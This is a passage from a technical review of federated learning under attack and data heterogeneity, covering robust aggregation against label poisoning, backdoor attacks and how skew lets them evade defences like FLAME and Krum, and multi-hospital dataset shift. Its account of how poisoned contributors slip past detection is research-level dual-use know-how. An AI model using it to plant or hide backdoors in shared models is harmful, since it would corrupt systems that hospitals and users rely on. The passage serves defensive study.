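| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 1.27 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 0.082 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| Lower bound | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | – |

When constants are included, the trimmed mean falls behind FABA because its ρ² has a factor equal to the number of honest contributors or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. All four upper bounds also share a factor of 15, while the lower bound has a factor of 1/8, so even where the mean is optimal in order, its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 120.

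With the constants included, the mean has a smaller bound than FABA only if A is less than about 2.9ξ, but the proof for softmax regression allows A to reach about 8ξ. The case for the mean therefore depends on how close A and ξ are when measured, and on how the rules perform in practice.

### Ten contributors, one of them poisoned

Peng's group tested the rules on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They divided each dataset among ten contributors at random, by a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, or with one class per contributor. One contributor relabelled its data, using either a fixed scheme or one that adapted to the current model. They also tested LFighter, a defence against label poisoning that clusters contributors' gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster.

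For softmax regression on MNIST with randomly divided data, every rule came close to the accuracy of attack-free training, but the mean was clearly the least accurate. At α = 1, FABA and LFighter did best. With one class per contributor, all rules fell well short of attack-free training, and the mean was the most accurate. The mean was also the most accurate for neural networks on both datasets with one class per contributor, where the trimmed mean failed. When the neural networks were trained on randomly divided data, the rules hardly differed, except that centred clipping did worse on CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack. With one class per contributor, the mean was still generally best when two or three of the ten contributors were poisoned, although every rule lost accuracy.

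The one-class test makes all the rules look worse because the poisoned contributor held the only training examples of its class. Even if a rule removed that contributor, the model could not have learned the class. A rule's score therefore depended largely on whether it kept the nine honest contributors, each of which looked like an outlier.

A more detailed test used a small neural network on MNIST and varied both α and the share of the poisoned contributor's labels that were false. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some settings.

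| α | False labels | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 1 | all | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.05 | none | 94.7 | 93.2 | 89.8 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| 0.05 | all | 85.7 | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 81.1 |
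| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The paper's title overstates its results. At α = 0.1, which Nguyen's review already classifies as extreme, the mean was 11 points less accurate than FABA and LFighter when all the attacker's labels were false. The mean was the best rule at every attack strength only at α = 0.01, where most contributors' data consists almost entirely of one or two digits.

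At α = 0.05, LFighter was 8.0 points better than the mean when all of the attacker's labels were false and 8.5 points worse when none were. If a server expects one of these two cases, it should choose LFighter over the mean only if it thinks an attack is at least slightly more likely than not.

A milder attack can also do more damage to a robust rule than a severe one. At α = 0.1, FABA reached 90.0% accuracy when 60% of the attacker's labels were false and 94.3% when 80% were. Presumably FABA discarded the attacker in the severe case because it stood out more, but discarded an honest contributor in the milder case. The paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so differences of a point or less mean little.

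### Training without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to networks in which each contributor combines its model with those of its neighbours. Each contributor applies a robust rule to only the few models it receives, so the rule's error depends on δ_max, the largest poisoned share in any honest contributor's neighbourhood, counting the contributor itself. If A and ξ are of the same order, the best robust rule in the class analysed has an error of order δ_max²ξ². A suitably weighted mean has an error of order δ²A², where δ is the poisoned share of the whole network, and the network's shape does not affect this final error.

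The experiments again used ten contributors, one of them poisoned. In one network, δ_max was 1/3 and δ was 1/10, so the squared factors were 0.11 and 0.01. Their ratio is only a rough guide, because the convergence theorem for robust rules does not cover this network. When contributors held separate classes, the weighted mean was the most accurate rule in this network, for softmax regression on MNIST and for a larger neural network on CIFAR-100. With identically distributed data, some robust rules did better.

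In another network, the contributors formed a line, with the poisoned one between two groups of honest contributors. The weighted mean again did best with separate classes. But this result depends on the poisoned contributor averaging and passing on models as instructed. A Byzantine contributor in the same position could send each group a different model.

### Attackers who choose the examples as well

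The limit on A for softmax regression depends on the size of the inputs, so a contributor that can fabricate inputs of any size may exceed it. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) studied contributors that follow the procedure on an entirely corrupted dataset. They proved that the excess loss can be at least of order (f/n) · G²/μ, and that a trimmed mean with local momentum achieves this order even against Byzantine contributors, which can send arbitrary updates. Protecting against arbitrary updates therefore does not worsen the best order of error that can be guaranteed against attackers with full control of their data.

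In the same paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues compare two ways of corrupting a tenth of all photographs. If one hospital in ten corrupts its whole dataset, the error is of order 0.1 · G²/μ. If every hospital has a tenth of its photographs corrupted, the error is of order 0.1 · σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients of single photographs within a hospital. They conclude that corrupting whole hospitals is worse when hospitals' data differ. By these formulas, this is true only if G² exceeds σ², which it may not, because photographs within one hospital can also vary a great deal.

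In some systems, an attacker who controls only its data has as much power as one who controls its gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows this for personalised federated learning, in which each contributor has its own model and a penalty keeps it near a shared one. The proof assumes that losses are convex and that the system learns any honest contributor's preferred model if that contributor supplies enough data. If false gradients that settle to a fixed value could steer the shared model to some target, a fabricated dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker wants. This works because the guarantee that lets an honest contributor with unusual data get its preferred model also lets an attacker get whatever local model it needs.

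The form of the penalty can limit this power. A contributor's pull on the shared model has no limit if the penalty grows with the squared distance between the contributor's model and the shared one, but it never exceeds a constant if the penalty grows with the distance itself. In the experiments, using the second penalty prevented the attacker from manipulating the shared model arbitrarily.

### Harm from correctly labelled data

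An attacker can do some harm without a single false label. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved a result for every training procedure, including procedures with built-in defences. Suppose that chance variation in the training data gives some bad outcome a probability μ without an attack. An attacker who controls a suitable set of k out of m contributors can then raise this probability to about

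μ^(1 − p·k/m)

where p limits how far each controlled contributor's examples may depart from their honest distribution. With p = 1 and half of the contributors, the attacker raises a probability of 1% to 10%. With one contributor in ten, it raises 1% to only 1.6%.

The attacker needs only examples that the contributor could have supplied honestly, and does harm by choosing which of them to submit. Inspecting individual photographs would therefore not reveal the attack. The proof assumes that the attacker can draw samples from every contributor's distribution, though it doesn't need to see their actual data.

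The theorem allows contributors to have different distributions, but its formula does not include the size of those differences. The vulnerability therefore persists when contributors differ, but the theorem gives no reason to think it grows as they differ more. If the bad outcome was impossible without an attack, the formula gives no increase.

The bad outcome can be a mistake on one chosen patient, which would hardly change the average loss. The mean's error bound does not rule out such a mistake or a backdoor. Peng's experiments used attacks meant to lower accuracy on ordinary images and measured only that accuracy, so they did not test for backdoors.

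## Controlled experiments that vary how classes are divided among contributors

Loss and clean accuracy may not reveal a backdoor, so several groups have measured attack success directly while varying how unevenly they divided the classes among contributors. Stronger label skew lowered attack success in some experiments and raised it in others, partly because the groups studied three different questions: how easily a backdoor enters a model trained with plain averaging, whether a defence can detect the attacker, and which contributors' users the backdoor affects.

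### Half of each round's contributors malicious

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, ran one of the earliest systematic tests, with small networks and attacks that researchers have since improved on. They capped the number of classes that a contributor could hold and expressed the cap as a Heterogeneity Index:

HI = 1 − (c − 1)/(C − 1)

Here C is the number of classes in the dataset and c is the maximum number of classes any contributor may hold. The index is 0 if contributors may hold every class and 1 if each may hold only one. With ten classes and a cap of five, the index is 0.56. With two classes, it can only be 0 or 1. The index cannot be converted to a value of α, because a cap on the number of classes does not fix their proportions.

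The tests used handwritten characters in 62 classes (FEMNIST, 179 contributors), tweets with positive or negative sentiment (Sent140, 50 contributors) and photographs (CIFAR-10, 200 contributors). About a tenth of the contributors took part in each round, or a fifth for the tweets. In the main test, half of each round's contributors were malicious and added a trigger to half of their training examples, and the server had no defence.

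For each value of the index, Zawad's group repeated the test ten times with different class mixes for the attackers. As the index rose, median attack success fell and the ten results varied more. The paper's explanation is that a contributor with few classes trains a model that fits those classes very closely, and the strong features it learns outweigh the trigger. The group did not test this explanation separately.

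Two features of the design limit what the result means. In the hospital example, five of the ten hospitals would have to be malicious, far more than most threat models assume. The attackers were also ordinary contributors picked at random, so a higher index skewed both their data and the honest contributors' data, and either or both could explain the fall in attack success.

The fall in attack success was not dependable protection either. Success fell much less as the index rose when attackers changed only the timing of the poisoned examples within local training. In one such test on FEMNIST, the poisoned examples made up just 0.2% of all training data.

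### The attackers' own mix of classes

Zawad and colleagues then held the honest contributors' data fixed and gave the attackers 25 different class mixes. Attack success varied widely across the mixes, but showed no clear pattern when the group varied the number of attackers and the amount of poisoned data. They concluded that the attackers' class mix mattered more than the number of attackers.

They measured how unusual a mix was by its chi-squared distance from the overall training data:

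χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)²/E_i

where O_i is the share of class i in the attackers' data and E_i is its share in all training data. If ten classes are equally common and the attackers hold all ten in equal amounts, the distance is 0. If they hold only five of the ten in equal amounts, it is 1.

Attack success fell steeply as the attackers' data moved further from the overall mix of classes. In the clearest test, the attackers matched their data to a description of the overall mix that was inaccurate to varying degrees. On FEMNIST, attack success was 91% when the description was accurate, 45% at a distance of 0.5 and 24% at 0.9. The corresponding figures were 84%, 33% and 18% on CIFAR-10, and 100%, 20% and 10% on Sent140. At least for this kind of attack, an attacker whose data resemble the whole federation's is therefore much more dangerous than one with a few classes.

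In the study by Zawad's group, skew weakened the backdoor on average but made attackers harder to detect. A common check computes the cosine similarity between a contributor's parameters and the previous joint model's, on the assumption that a poisoned model points in an unusual direction. The group applied this check to the last layer of the network. As the index rose, honest contributors' similarity to the joint model fell, in some cases below the attackers'. In those cases, a threshold strict enough to exclude the attackers would also exclude those honest contributors.

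A server can sometimes weaken a backdoor without identifying who planted it. In one test, the server retrained every contributor's model on a representative reference set before averaging. Attack success fell from 76% to 26% on CIFAR-10, from 96% to 21% on FEMNIST and from 100% to 36% on Sent140. However, the reference set was a tenth the size of the whole training dataset, and few servers would have a reference set that large.

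The paper also reports success rates of 23% or less when contributors had to wait at least 20 rounds before taking part again. This is hard to reconcile with the described set-up, in which 20 of the 200 contributors take part in each round. Everyone would have taken part after ten rounds, and nobody would be eligible for the next ten.

### One attacker with a balanced sample

Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu found the opposite effect of skew in their clothing experiment, with one malicious contributor among ten. Attack success rose from 64.3% at α = 1 to 69.8% at α = 0.5 and 77.3% at α = 0.25, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, attack success had little room to rise and went from 89.7% to 91.5%. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the increase on both datasets is larger than the variation between runs would suggest.

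The important difference from the 2021 study is that the attacker always held 1,000 images drawn uniformly from the whole training set, whatever the value of α. Only the honest contributors' data became more skewed, while the attacker kept the kind of mix that had worked best for Zawad and colleagues.

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible mechanism. They measured the angles between contributors' updates on FEMNIST and found that honest updates pointed in more widely scattered directions as α fell and the data became more skewed. Scattered updates partly cancel when the server averages them, so an attacker who pushes in the same direction every round has more influence. But when attackers trained on their own poisoned data, skew in that data scattered their updates too, which weakened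 the attack.

The attack that Lai's group designed avoids the second effect. The compromised contributors pool their data, train one backdoored model and all steer the joint model towards it. The paper derives a lower limit on the share of contributors that the attackers must control:

|C|/|N| ≥ (2 − σ² − μ²)/(a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angles between honest updates and the attackers' combined update, and a and b are the bounds of a random factor that scales the attackers' updates. With a + b = 1.9, as in the experiments, the limit falls from 44% to 21% when μ² + σ² rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so fewer attackers are enough when there is more scatter.

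The formula is not a reliable forecast. It counts an attack as successful if the joint model moves any closer to the backdoored one in a single round, which is a much weaker condition than having a working backdoor. It also replaces the cosine of each angle with an approximation that is accurate only for small angles, so it gives a negative share when all honest updates are at right angles to the attackers'.

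Extreme skew made plain averaging only slightly more vulnerable in most of these tests. With 1% of contributors compromised and no defence, average attack success was already 79.9% at α = 100, where classes were divided almost evenly, compared with 80.0% at α = 1 and 83.3% at α = 0.01. The success of two older attacks, tested on tweets from 5,600 contributors, also changed only modestly across this range. Under one personalised training method, attack success rose slightly as the data became more similar.

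### How the effect depends on the aggregation rule

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows the largest changes with α. It studies attacks by a single contributor among 100. Ten contributors took part in each round, so the malicious one would take part about five times on average during the 50 rounds of the attack. *DOPA* measured attack success on CIFAR-10 over the ten rounds after the attack.

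The paper that introduced the DOPA attack compared it with A3FL, a 2023 attack that adapts its trigger to the current joint model. DOPA looks for a trigger that works on several simulated versions of the model. The table gives attack success in per cent for plain averaging and six of the twelve defences.

| Rule | A3FL, α = 0.9 | A3FL, α = 0.1 | DOPA, α = 0.9 | DOPA, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
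| Plain averaging | 99 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 11 | 71 | 43 | 47 |
| Zeno | 9 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 89 | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| FLAME | 8 | 12 | 99 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13 | 1 | 100 | 76 |
| Trimmed mean | 23 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

As skew increased, the A3FL attack's success rate fell from 99.20% to 17.02% under plain averaging but rose from 11.18% to 70.62% under Krum. Of the thirteen rules, A3FL did better with stronger skew under only three: Krum, FLAME and Zeno, which ranks updates by a suspicion score.

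Krum returns a single update. If honest updates are scattered and Krum picks the attacker's, as in the hospital example, the honest contributors therefore have no influence in that round. Plain averaging would have given the attacker about a tenth of the weight.

At α = 0.1, the attack succeeded more often under Krum, Zeno and FoolsGold than under plain averaging with no defence. FoolsGold reduces the weight of contributors whose updates are similar, because colluding attackers tend to send similar updates. It can therefore miss an attacker who works alone, and it may reduce the weight of honest contributors whose updates are similar because they hold the same few classes.

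The low figures for the median and the trimmed mean do not clearly show that these rules defend better under skew, because A3FL was already much weaker at α = 0.1 without a defence. The results for α = 0.1 also omit clean accuracy, so they do not show whether the rules removed useful knowledge along with the backdoor. Rules that discard unusual contributions may do this. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, the median ignored rare digits when contributors held different classes.

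DOPA's results suggest that A3FL's success fell under plain averaging because of a weakness in A3FL, not because skew protects the joint model. Qin and colleagues argue that a trigger fitted to one version of the joint model stops working when very different honest updates keep changing that model. DOPA's trigger must work on several versions, and its success changed by less than ten points under every rule except the median. The two attacks also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

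Chance may also have affected the results. These experiments had one attacker, and at α = 0.1 a contributor typically holds only a few classes. The 2021 results show how much an attacker's class mix can matter. The tables give single figures with no measure of spread.

### Detection at different values of α

*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of which contributors a defence rejects as α changes. The researchers trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious. Each round had 16 honest contributors and 4 malicious ones. The attackers used 3DFed, which adjusts their updates according to whether the server seems to have accepted earlier ones.

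FLAME, a defence from 2022, groups updates that point in similar directions, discards the rest, and then clips the remaining updates and adds noise. Its score was 86.09% at α = 10, where the contributors' class mixes are similar, but only 33.1% at α = 0.9, 32.6% at α = 0.5 and 31.7% at α = 0.2. This score is not a detection rate. It averages four percentages:

score = [clean accuracy + (100 − attack success) + attackers rejected + (100 − honest contributors rejected)]/4

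Plain averaging, which rejects no contributors, scored about 47% at every α, so by this measure FLAME was worse than using no defence once the data were skewed.

The separate figures show what happened. At α = 10, FLAME rejected all four attackers and on average five of the sixteen honest contributors, which left eleven honest updates. At α = 0.5 and α = 0.2, it rejected nine honest contributors and no attackers, which left seven honest updates and four malicious ones. It kept eleven updates in both cases, but the attackers' share of the average went from zero to 36%, well above their original 20%. Attack success rose from 9.7% to about 97%. (Wan's group counted images already in the target class, so a model with no backdoor would score about 10%.)

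Nearly all of this change occurred between α = 10 and α = 0.9, a level of skew that Qin's group calls mild. Stronger skew made little difference. Skew alone did not defeat FLAME, which failed only when honest updates were scattered and the attack could blend in with them. At α = 0.9 on CIFAR-10, FLAME still rejected every attacker in tests of two other attacks, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rejected every attacker that used 3DFed.

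Under plain averaging, attack success stayed between 95.7% and 98.4% at all four values of α. Skew therefore had almost no effect on how often this backdoor worked against the undefended model, but it determined whether FLAME could detect the attackers.

Similar data do not always make detection easier. FLDetector predicts each contributor's next update from its earlier ones and rejects contributors whose updates differ from the prediction. With similar data (α = 10), it rejected every honest contributor and kept every attacker. With less similar data (α = 0.2), it rejected nobody and did no worse than plain averaging. Wan and colleagues suspect that the 3DFed attack alters its models less when contributors' data are similar, which would make the attackers the most predictable contributors.

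A defence can work under skew if it measures something other than an update's distance from the rest. MARS, which Wan's group proposed, uses a model's parameters to estimate how strongly each neuron can amplify small changes in its input, because these estimates tend to be high for neurons that respond to a trigger. At all four values of α, it rejected every attacker and no honest contributor. However, attackers who knew of the method could suppress this signal, and MARS then rejected nearly all the honest contributors and none of the attackers. A modified version, which accepts the larger of two groups, withstood this attack but needs an honest majority.

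The defence in *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) looks for contributors whose models' internal responses vary unusually little, on the reasoning that a backdoor must keep working reliably from round to round. The server needs a reference set of 64 examples to compute these responses. The defence also checks for unusually large updates. Across several kinds of skew, the average attack success rate was about 1.67%.

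Skew can also help attacks meant only to lower accuracy. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, recalibrated existing attacks to match how widely honest updates vary when data is skewed. It reports that differences between contributors give attackers more opportunity to poison the model, and that tests with uncalibrated attacks can therefore make a defence look safer than it is.

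A defence that stops the backdoor may also greatly reduce clean accuracy. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu tested robust learning rate, which counts how many contributors' updates would raise each parameter and how many would lower it. If the majority is too small, the server moves the parameter the opposite way. Honest contributors with different classes often disagree, so the rule can reverse useful changes. On the clothing pictures, it kept attack success below 4% at every α. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.25, clean accuracy fell from 71.8% to 57.1%, and the gap between the best and worst classes grew from 57 to 90 points, so accuracy on the worst class was below 10% on average. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 20% at α = 1 and 30% at α = 0.25, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 21 points, so the increase may be due to chance.

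Lai and colleagues found the same trade-off in much larger federations. Krum lowered clean accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, and robust learning rate lowered it by 62. Two other defences, which clip updates or add noise to them, preserved more accuracy but allowed attack success rates of about 90% in some settings.

### Which contributors' users are affected

Most of these studies measured attack success on one shared test set, so it is unclear from them whether some contributors' users are at greater risk. Lai's group instead tested each contributor's model on that contributor's own held-out data and found large differences between contributors that were hidden in the average. With 0.5% of contributors compromised, the attack could succeed more than 70% of the time for 15% of honest contributors, even with a defence in place.

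On FEMNIST, the researchers ranked honest contributors by the sum of their clean accuracy and attack success, then compared their labels with those in the attackers' pooled data. They measured similarity as the cosine between cumulative class counts, where 1 means identical proportions.

| Honest contributors, by rank | Attack success (%) | Similarity to attackers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.5 | 0.95 |
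| Rest of the top 25% | 67.1 | 0.91 |
| Rest of the top 50% | 58.2 | 0.90 |
| Bottom 50% | 31.6 | 0.85 |

Attack success decreases from the top of the table to the bottom partly because the ranking was itself partly based on attack success. The similarity column is more informative, since the ranking did not use labels. Contributors whose classes resembled the attackers' were more vulnerable to the attack, presumably because their own training pushed the model in similar directions and did less to undo the backdoor.

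For the hospitals, this would mean that an attacker with a typical mix of patients endangers the eight ordinary hospitals more than the specialist. However, defences are more likely to reject the specialist's updates. Its unusual data could therefore protect its patients from a backdoor but also exclude them from the benefits of joint training. The difference in exposure arises mainly when each hospital adapts the joint model to its own data. If all the hospitals use an identical model, their exposure can differ only because they give it different photographs.

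In *FedLSG* (2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues make a related argument about whole federations. They trained models to classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They compared dividing the nodes among contributors at random with dividing them by community, which gives each contributor a densely connected part of the graph. Twelve of the twenty contributors were malicious and could alter only their own data.

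Without a defence, attacks succeeded more often in three of four tests when the data were divided randomly than when they were divided by community. The success rates were 90.0% and 83.3% on Flickr, a network of images; 99.8% and 95.2% on the citation network Pubmed; and 99.9% and 95.4% on a large network of research papers. On the small citation network Citeseer, the rates were 48.6% and 47.8%, too close to count as a difference. Zhou and colleagues explain that poisoned updates influence honest contributors more easily when everyone's data are alike. Dividing the data by community also changes which links each contributor can see, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label skew.

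### Comparing the designs

The next table lists the main results, with details that might explain their direction. The last column gives attack success from the weakest to the strongest skew tested.

| Study and setting | Attackers | Attackers' own data | Defence | Effect of stronger skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zawad and colleagues: characters, tweets, photographs | 50% of each round | Skewed like the others' | None | Falls |
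| Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu: clothing | 1 of 10 | Balanced | None | Rises, 64% to 77% |
| Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu: photographs | 1 of 10 | Balanced | None | Rises slightly, 90% to 91% |
| Lai and colleagues: tweets, characters | 1% | Pooled among attackers | None | Rises slightly, 80% to 83% |
| Qin and colleagues: photographs, A3FL | 1 of 100 | Skewed like the others' | None | Falls, 99% to 17% |
| Qin and colleagues: photographs, A3FL | 1 of 100 | Skewed like the others' | Krum | Rises, 11% to 71% |
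| Wan and colleagues: photographs, 3DFed | 20% | Skewed, sharing allowed | None | Almost none, 96% to 97% |
| Wan and colleagues: photographs, 3DFed | 20% | Skewed, sharing allowed | FLAME | Rises, 10% to 97% |
| Wan and colleagues: photographs, 3DFed | 20% | Skewed, sharing allowed | MARS | None, 9% to 9% |
| Zhou and colleagues: graphs | 60% | One community each | None | Falls by 1 to 7 points |

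The number of attackers does not explain why, in experiments without a defence, attack success rose with skew in some studies and fell in others. It fell as skew increased in the two studies where at least half of the contributors were malicious, and rose in two where few were malicious. But the largest fall, from 99% to 17%, occurred with a single attacker among 100 contributors.

Differences in the attackers' own data fit the pattern better. Attack success rose where the attackers had a balanced sample or pooled their data. It fell, or was already too high to change much, where their data were as skewed as everyone else's. Pooling helps because even contributors with one class each can cover many classes together. In the tweet dataset, for instance, 1% of the contributors is 56 people, who together have almost certainly written both positive and negative tweets.

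This explanation rests on comparisons between studies that also differ in dataset, model and attack. Zawad's group varied the attackers' mix of classes while holding the honest data fixed, and Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu did the reverse. Varying both independently would show how large each effect is and whether one depends on the other, but no study in the table did this. The evidence that skew in the honest data helps an attacker is also weaker than the evidence on the attackers' mix, because the skew had a large effect only on the clothing pictures.

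When a defence is used, whether skew helps or hinders the attacker depends on the particular attack and defence. If scattered honest updates hide attackers, skew should help them most against rules that assess an update by its distance or direction from the others. Krum's failure against A3FL and FLAME's failure against 3DFed fit this prediction. But FLAME held up well against A3FL, whose success rose only from 8% to 12%, and FLDetector did worse when contributors' data were similar. Zhou's group proposed a defence that combines fixed rules with a language model's assessment of suspicious links and contributors, and its results were also mixed. On Pubmed, attack success was 42.3% with the division by community and 8.8% with the random division, while on the large network of research papers it was 30.2% and 38.4%. The Pubmed gap is uncertain, because the paper's main results give 32.3% for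 the same attack and division by community.

Resemblance between contributors explains who is at risk better than it explains average attack success. This explanation is consistent with the graph results, where dividing data by community leaves fewer honest contributors who resemble an attacker. But if resemblance were the main influence on the average, attack success in the experiments by Lai and colleagues should have fallen as α decreased, and instead it rose slightly. Strong skew in those experiments widened the differences between contributors, so a nearly constant average could hide a growing risk for those most like the attackers.

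## Experiments on datasets that differ in style or source

Dividing one dataset among contributors by class doesn't change how the examples in each class look. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, patients and record-keeping. These differences can reduce a joint model's accuracy even without an attacker, and even when all the data are in one place.

### When a second hospital makes the model worse

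In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on chest X-rays from one hospital with models trained on X-rays from two. They used four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images and nine labels, such as pneumonia, oedema (fluid in the lungs) and "no finding". The test images always came from both hospitals. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the label at each hospital). Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 settings. In 47 of these (43%), adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy, even though it made the training data more like the test data.

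The likely cause is that the model learns to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and uses that to predict the diagnosis. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 250 of A's show oedema but only 10 of B's. (The real rates in two of the collections are 26.0% and 1.2%.) At both hospitals, a shadow appears on 80% of the X-rays with oedema and on 10% of those without. B's scanner leaves a faint mark on every image.

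At hospital A, the shadow appears on 200 X-rays with oedema and 75 without, so a model trained on A alone makes the fewest mistakes by diagnosing oedema whenever the shadow is present. At hospital B, the shadow appears on 8 X-rays with oedema and 99 without. A model trained on both hospitals therefore makes the fewest mistakes if it never diagnoses oedema on an image with the scanner mark.

| Group | Accuracy, trained on A | Accuracy, trained on A and B |
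|---|---|---|
| A, with oedema (250) | 80% | 80% |
| A, without oedema (750) | 90% | 90% |
| B, with oedema (10) | 80% | 0% |
| B, without oedema (990) | 90% | 100% |

Accuracy over all 2,000 images rises from 88.7% to 93.3%, while worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to zero. This result depends on the scanner mark. Without it, the model could not tell the hospitals apart and would still do best to diagnose oedema whenever the shadow was present, because the shadow appears on 208 images with oedema and 174 without across both hospitals.

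The example also shows why earlier work reached a more favourable conclusion. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that combining two hospitals' X-rays improved average accuracy, which can happen while one small group does much worse. Knowing the hospital doesn't help a model decide which of B's patients are ill, although using it as a clue is not a mistake if average accuracy is the goal and disease rates stay the same.

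Real X-rays carry strong marks of their source. Compton's group trained networks to name the hospital from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels at the centre of the image. The networks were right 73% of the time when choosing among four hospitals, and 99.6% of the time when they only had to identify which of two pairs of collections an image came from. Networks trained to detect disease also picked up this information. A linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from their internal features, even for hospitals whose images the network had never trained on. The same features predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy.

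If models use the hospital as a shortcut for diagnosis, accuracy should rise for patients the shortcut gets right (those with the disease at the hospital with the higher rate and those without it at the other) and fall for everyone else. Compton and colleagues found both changes in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell. Adding a hospital with little disease could also make a model less likely to diagnose the disease in any patient. That alone would instead lower accuracy for sick patients at both hospitals and raise it for healthy patients at both.

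The harm was usually greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Extra data nearly always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see, which makes the hospital a more useful clue. Median worst-group accuracy was only 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so these models were poor for some patients in any case. The researchers acknowledge that using worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, which they did not do, might have improved the two-hospital models.

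### When balancing the data helps

One remedy is to make the disease equally common at both hospitals. Compton's group did this by discarding X-rays, usually of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower rate. In the worked example, B would keep its 10 X-rays with oedema and 30 of the others. The shadow would then appear on about 8 images with oedema and 3 without, so diagnosing oedema when it appears would again be the better choice at B. However, B would lose 960 of its 1,000 images.

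Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but a model trained on one hospital's data was still better in 14 of the 47. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it removed useful data. It helped most when the two hospitals' disease rates were far apart.

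The balanced two-hospital model was worse than the one-hospital model in 27% of the 108 settings, compared with 43% without balancing. When every training set had the same size, the figures were 16% with balancing and 51% without. The data lost in balancing therefore seems to explain only some of the balanced model's failures.

Compton and colleagues draw on earlier theory to give another reason why balancing can fail. Balancing makes hospital and disease independent across the whole dataset, but they may still be related among images that look alike. Suppose a hazy patch can come from either disease or a particular scanner. Evidence that the image came from that scanner then makes disease less likely, so a model can still gain by guessing the hospital. In the theory, this happens when the image does not fully reveal its source. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a collapsed part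 of the lung), and the atelectasis models' features were the least informative about the hospital, identifying it 93% of the time instead of 99%.

### Choosing which sources to add

A hospital that wants more data has to weigh the benefit of extra examples against the risk that they fit its own patients poorly. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) studied this trade-off with models that predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using records from twelve US hospitals. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training records and 400 test records. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

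The effect of adding another hospital's records depended heavily on the pair of hospitals. With a simple linear model, adding records from hospital 443 (the database identifies hospitals by number) raised AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. Sometimes training only on another hospital's records worked better than training on a hospital's own. At hospital 73, a model trained only on hospital 199's records had an AUC 0.06 higher than one trained on hospital 73's.

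Shen's group describes the cost of outside data with a divergence, a number that measures how far two distributions differ. Suppose m of the n training records come from the hospital itself, with divergence δ₁ from its test data, and the rest come from elsewhere, with divergence δ₂. In the simplest case, the divergence of the whole training set is

δ(n) = (m/n) · δ₁ + (1 − m/n) · δ₂

If δ₁ is 0 and δ₂ is 0.4, the formula gives a hospital with 1,500 records a divergence of 0.2 if it adds 1,500 outside records and 0.3 if it adds 4,500. For the family of divergences in the paper's proofs, the formula gives an upper bound on the true value. A larger divergence raises the theoretical upper bound on the model's error, while a larger dataset reduces the error due to chance. The theory does not determine which effect is stronger for a given hospital.

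To choose between sources without training a full model on each, Shen and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's. The score is the average probability with which the classifier assigns the candidate's records to the candidate. A score near 0.5 means the records are hard to tell apart, and a score near 1 means they are very different. The target hospital adds data from the candidates with the lowest scores first.

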